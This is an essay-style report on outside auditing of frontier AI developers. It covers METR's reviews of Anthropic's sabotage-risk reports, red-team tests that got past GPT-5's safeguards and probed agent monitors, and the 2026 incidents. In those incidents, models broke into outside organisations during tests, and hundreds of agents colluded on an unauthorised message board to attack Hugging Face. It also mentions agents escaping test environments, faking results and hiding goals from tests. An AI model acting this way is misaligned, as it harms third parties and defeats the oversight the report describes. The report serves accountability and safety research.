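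In January 2026 only level 1 was in use, and the writers thought levels 3 and 4 were not yet feasible. They recommended level 1 for all advanced AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They very roughly estimated that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and levels 3 and 4 several million a year. A $1 million audit would cost 0.2% of the yearly revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer in California, so cost is a weak objection to level 2.

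An accurate audit of one model can also mislead people about the company. A developer may have strong safeguards on its public model and weaker ones on a model that only its staff use. If an auditor examines only the public model and correctly reports that its safeguards work, readers may think this applies to the whole company. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls this an abstraction error and therefore recommends auditing companies as a whole.

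### What METR found in Anthropic's reports

In its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR agreed with Anthropic that the Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage, in which a model acting on its own contributes to a later catastrophe. METR assessed Anthropic's argument rather than building its own. A reviewer who works this way can test each step of the argument but is less likely to notice a danger the developer never considered.

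METR next examined Anthropic's February 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6, in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*. Anthropic supplied the unredacted text and answered more than two dozen questions. Anthropic had described eight ways a model might commit sabotage and judged that each added little risk. METR agreed about five of them and mostly agreed about the other three. METR was unsure about the supporting claim that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. Models sometimes recognise a test, and METR knew of minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed.

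METR could also judge what Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR thought that publishing the five redacted passages would have done Anthropic some harm without telling the public much more about the risk, although part of one passage could have stayed in. Readers of the online platforms' risk reports had no comparable assessment of what had been removed.

METR learned of problems that Anthropic's report didn't mention. An automatic scan of the model's training tasks had failed on 4% of them, and staff had given those only a basic check. An experiment on how well the model could do suspicious side tasks unnoticed also had flaws. These probably made the model look more capable than it was, so not all of Anthropic's errors were in its favour.

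Anthropic had more trouble defending its claim that Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. The model had done so well on most of the company's tests of autonomy that they could no longer show its limits, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. As METR explains in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, the survey's crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The most reassuring answer available was that this was unlikely, with a chance below 50%, so someone who put the chance at 45% would have given the same answer as someone who put it at 0.1%.

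Five of the 16 participants first gave a more worrying answer. Anthropic went back to those five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR found that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed the staff hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.

Rechecking only the worrying answers would bias a survey even if everyone were honest. Suppose four people tick the wrong box by accident, two giving a worrying answer and two a reassuring one. A company that rechecks only the worrying answers will correct the first two mistakes and leave the other two in place.

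METR said it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because the model had been on sale for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. METR expected Anthropic to correct the miscounted answer, and it published one review of the original report and another that took the correction into account (METR, 2026).

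METR also objected that Anthropic had asked only about full automation. Research could still speed up enormously if AI did all the experiments and people only chose the direction. By November this had become the main question. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

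One way to cross that threshold is for AI progress to double in speed, with automation as the plausible main cause. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that METR estimates roughly a doubling, with a range from 1.3 to 3 times. Six weeks earlier, Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. The two estimates are compatible, so METR broadly confirmed Anthropic's measurement. But METR's estimate is close to the required doubling, while Anthropic's minimum is below it, and Anthropic decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

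The public can check little of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a serious reason, though it also suits a company with competitors. Readers have to trust METR's judgement, but METR has less reason than Anthropic to play the risk down.

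### Testing the model and its safeguards

Outside testers can look for flaws without starting from the developer's argument. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 describes work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. OpenAI let the institute see prototype safeguards and how its monitoring worked. The testers found several ways to get the model to answer requests it should have refused. OpenAI's monitor flagged the resulting answers in most cases, but one method got past every layer of protection. OpenAI said it was fixing the flaw.

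OpenAI argued that a real attacker would have set off many alerts while developing such a method and would have lost the account. This is plausible, since the institute had inside information that attackers lack. Having this information makes the test harsher than everyday use, and better at finding weaknesses before somebody steals the same information. In this case OpenAI's report did include the institute's finding, but described it in OpenAI's own words.

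METR has tested the systems that companies use to monitor their own AI agents. According to METR's list of its work, one of its employees spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring, and a METR employee and someone from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent three weeks on OpenAI's. They found several new vulnerabilities at each company. A developer can accurately report that it monitors its agents even when the monitoring has vulnerabilities that outsiders can find within three weeks.

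Outside testing can create new hazards. The UK institute reported an incident during its tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and all the break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 happened in tests built by one outside partner. Hiring outsiders adds another organisation that can make mistakes, and a popular supplier could repeat a mistake at several developers.

### Did anyone foresee the summer of 2026?

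Developers had been publishing assessments of dangerous behaviour for years before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models. Did any of those assessments prepare readers for these incidents?

Anthropic's February report on Opus 4.6 covered eight kinds of sabotage, including a model copying itself out of the company and running on its own, a lasting unauthorised deployment inside Anthropic, and interference in other AI developers or in governments. It did not include a break-in at an unrelated organisation during a test. That omission is defensible, because the report dealt with acts that lead to a catastrophe, and these incidents didn't. But METR, the outside reviewer, had agreed that low risk along those eight routes meant low sabotage risk overall, so its review didn't add to the list.

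Neither of them knew about another incident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January 2026. Nobody at the company had noticed it when the February report on that model came out.

Anthropic had used an AI agent to search about 141,000 test transcripts for the July disclosure, but the search missed a set of them. Staff discovered the gap in August while assembling transcripts for METR. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This review found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. The outside check exposed the gap before METR read anything, because Anthropic had to put its records in order first. The finding that there were no more such incidents still depends on Claude's reading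 of what Claude models did.

The January incident might not have changed the February verdict. Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An attack is weaker evidence of bad goals when the model believes the targets are imaginary than when it knows they are real. Anthropic later seems to have doubted how much this excuses the model's behavior. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin, the Encode lawyer who disputed OpenAI's reading of its framework, complains that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, and later retreated from that.

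The discovery does weaken one of METR's arguments. METR (2026) wrote in March that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not been in public use for weeks without major incidents. Public use differs from a test, but in both cases a lack of reported incidents is good evidence only if people notice incidents when they happen. Suppose that 10% of models are prone to serious misbehaviour, that such a model has a 60% chance of causing an incident in its first weeks, and that other models never do. If people notice every incident, first weeks with no reports lower the estimated chance that a model is prone to serious misbehaviour from 10% to about 4%. If they notice only a quarter of incidents, the estimate falls to about 9%.

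OpenAI's foresight is harder to judge. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model that mainly drove the attack was an internal prototype that the company didn't intend to release, so it would not have had a system card. OpenAI's compliance framework may not have covered it either. OpenAI's confidential summaries for California might have mentioned it, but the public can't read them. An auditor who had examined only OpenAI's products would have missed the prototype, which is the kind of "abstraction error" that *Frontier AI Auditing* warned about six months earlier.

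METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an outside assessment, came closer to a forecast than the developers' own reports did. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but couldn't make them hard to shut down. It expected this limit to weaken considerably within months.

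In July, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart during a cybersecurity test organised themselves without anyone's permission. This only partly matches what METR had described, because OpenAI had started the agents itself, and their activity faded once many of the runs ended. METR had also said only "plausibly", which would have been consistent with no incident at all, so it deserves credit more for looking in the right place than for predicting the event. One of the people who later investigated the attack wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had not expected it.

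Outsiders contributed more after the attack on Hugging Face. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI and read its agents' messages and reasoning. They concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. People had previously thought one or two agents were responsible, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI published its own report the same day. The investigators hadn't seen it and didn't vouch for it, but OpenAI had drawn on their work, so the two reports are only partly independent.

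Later risk reports don't yet show how much the developers learned. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discusses containing and monitoring models during training and testing. But it describes the situation as of 15 July, two weeks before the company disclosed its first three incidents, so that discussion may not reflect anything learned from them, and the next report will be better evidence of what the company learned.

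### Who pays, who chooses and who may publish

METR takes no payment from developers for these assessments. It is funded by donations, and raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It accepts free use of models, which was worth about $400,000 in the OpenAI investigation. Free use can't pay salaries, so it is less of a temptation than a fee. METR depends more on developers for access, because a developer can decline to invite it back.

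Developers also influence which models outsiders examine. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations since 2023. METR did 12 in partnership with the developers, always OpenAI or Anthropic. It did the other three without the developers' involvement, on DeepSeek and Qwen models that anyone can download.

Anthropic says in its policy only that it will "work towards a practice of" seeking comprehensive outside review of its Risk Reports, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review itself, which would take the choice away from managers, but it had not done so for the August report, according to his post *Anthropic Risk Report*.

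The terms of publication have varied from one piece of work to the next:

| METR's work | What the developer could do | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Review of Anthropic's February 2026 report on automated research | Veto publication or redact | No redactions |
| Report on four developers, February to March 2026 | Leave without anyone saying so; redact its own information | METR mentioned only the redactions it thought highly relevant |
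| Investigation of the Hugging Face attack | Set the scope; redact non-public information | OpenAI removed some figures and limited quotations, but gave more access when METR pointed out gaps |
| Review of Anthropic's August 2026 report on misalignment | Veto publication or redact | No redactions; METR made small changes after comments |
| Assessment of research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Redact non-public information | Anthropic removed most of the best evidence, and METR could say so |

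A veto can affect a review even if the developer never uses it, because the reviewers know about it while they write. METR acknowledges such pressures. In the report on four developers, it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that had little bearing on the risk, and it avoided inviting comparisons between the companies. One reader of that report commented that the evaluator "needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation". In the OpenAI investigation, METR worried that a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting investigators.

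The silent exit is the most serious of these terms. If six companies had joined and the two with the worst results had left, readers would have seen the same four names. METR would reply that it had to start somewhere, and that companies wouldn't have shown anyone their internal models on stricter terms. That was probably true in early 2026, and the terms did improve, but it is a poor reason to keep the silent exit in future rounds.

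OpenAI's limits on the incident investigation drew a similar complaint. The investigation excluded earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company's planned fixes. A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wanted investigators to have the access that America's National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, by law if necessary. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has itself asked for independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. METR had counted 44 incidents in which agents defied their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results.

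*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends standard contracts, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods before people move between auditors and developers. It also recommends a body to supervise the auditors, like the one that oversees American accounting firms. The field is small enough to need such rules. Dean Ball, who contributed to that paper and advised on the Carnegie study of California's law, now works for OpenAI, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the study's writers, is now at Anthropic, as Ziosi and her colleagues disclose. Such moves are legal and may spread good practice, but an auditor who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to judge it leniently.

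### How a check became a formality

On 2 September 2006 a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The year before, the aircraft's makers and the Ministry of Defence had finished its *safety case*, a written argument with supporting evidence that it was safe to fly. The government asked the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave to find out how they had missed the danger, and he published the Nimrod Review in 2009.

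BAE Systems, the manufacturer, drew up most of the safety case. A project team at the ministry accepted it, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. Haddon-Cave found that all three had assumed the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the work as documenting what they already believed.

BAE left more than 40% of the hazards open and more than 30% unclassified, yet gave its customer the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ approved the work without having read BAE's reports. The project team rated the fire hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft as "tolerable". Each organisation was reassured by the others' involvement, so the three layers of checking gave little more protection than one would have.

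METR's reviews of Anthropic have not gone this way. METR read the reports, published its objections and said when the evidence was inadequate. But it also relied on weeks without major incidents, which resembles a much milder form of the argument from 30 years of flying. The pressure to treat reviews as a formality will also grow if dozens of people have to complete them every year to a deadline.

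Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases", so that people would start by looking for danger. He also thought they should be short, easy to understand and "home-grown", written by the people who run the equipment rather than by contractors. This supports leaving the assessment with the developer, provided that somebody else reads it properly. That is harder when the assessment is long, and the chapter on misalignment in Anthropic's August report runs to more than 60 pages.

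### Making outside checks compulsory

Illinois will be the first American state to require audits. Under SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, large developers must have an independent audit every year from 1 January 2028. Mondaq reports that auditors must examine the models' risks and the safeguards against them, and that auditors and developers may not have a financial interest in each other. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the audit report, and must give the report itself to the state's emergency management agency or attorney general on request.

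The law requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but AI safety has no settled standards of that kind. The first auditors will therefore play a large part in writing them, and a developer that wants an easy audit could choose the firm with the lowest standards. The ban on financial interests plainly covers shares, but it may not cover fees. If it doesn't, a developer could pay its auditor every year and replace any auditor it found too critical.

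Any compulsory audit may face a shortage of competent auditors, which would favour cheap checklists. The delay until 2028 gives auditing groups time to recruit, although developers compete for the same people. A yearly audit may also be out of date within weeks, because companies replace and reconfigure their models so often. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests yearly or half-yearly checks for things that change slowly, such as who makes decisions, with extra reviews after major releases and incidents.

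Developers can also object that auditors are a security risk. METR disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. Auditors can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and equipment, as the investigators at OpenAI did, but the developer can then more easily see what they are looking for.

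California doesn't require developers to use outside assessors. AB 1405, a bill introduced in the state assembly in 2025, proposed a public register where AI auditors would enrol with a state agency and people could report an auditor's misconduct. Enrolment would show only that an auditor exists and has given its details, so the register might make auditors look officially approved when nobody has examined their work. Its defenders can reply that complaints about auditors are useful only if someone collects them, and that the state can't strike off bad auditors without a register. Ziosi and her colleagues think California must strengthen its whole system of outside assessment.

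In September 2026 Anthropic promised to host embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company for long periods, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could see a risk assessment while staff were still debating it, and would know whether it influenced the release. A reviewer who arrives afterwards has to reconstruct this from minutes. The three-week tests of monitoring systems were a small version of this arrangement.

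Evaluators who spend months working beside a developer's staff may come to share their assumptions. American bank supervisors have long stationed examiners inside large banks. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York by David Beim, a finance professor, found that its supervisors were too deferential to the banks. Developers could reduce this risk by taking evaluators from two organisations, rotating them and having a third party pay them. The evaluators would still learn things that visitors could not.

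The promise is also voluntary, and it didn't change the terms of work already under way. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explained in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they had started before Anthropic announced its new arrangements and had seen only the internal version of the report. They expected different terms in future. The first thing to check in those terms is whether evaluators may tell the public, without the company's approval, that it has refused them something or dismissed them.
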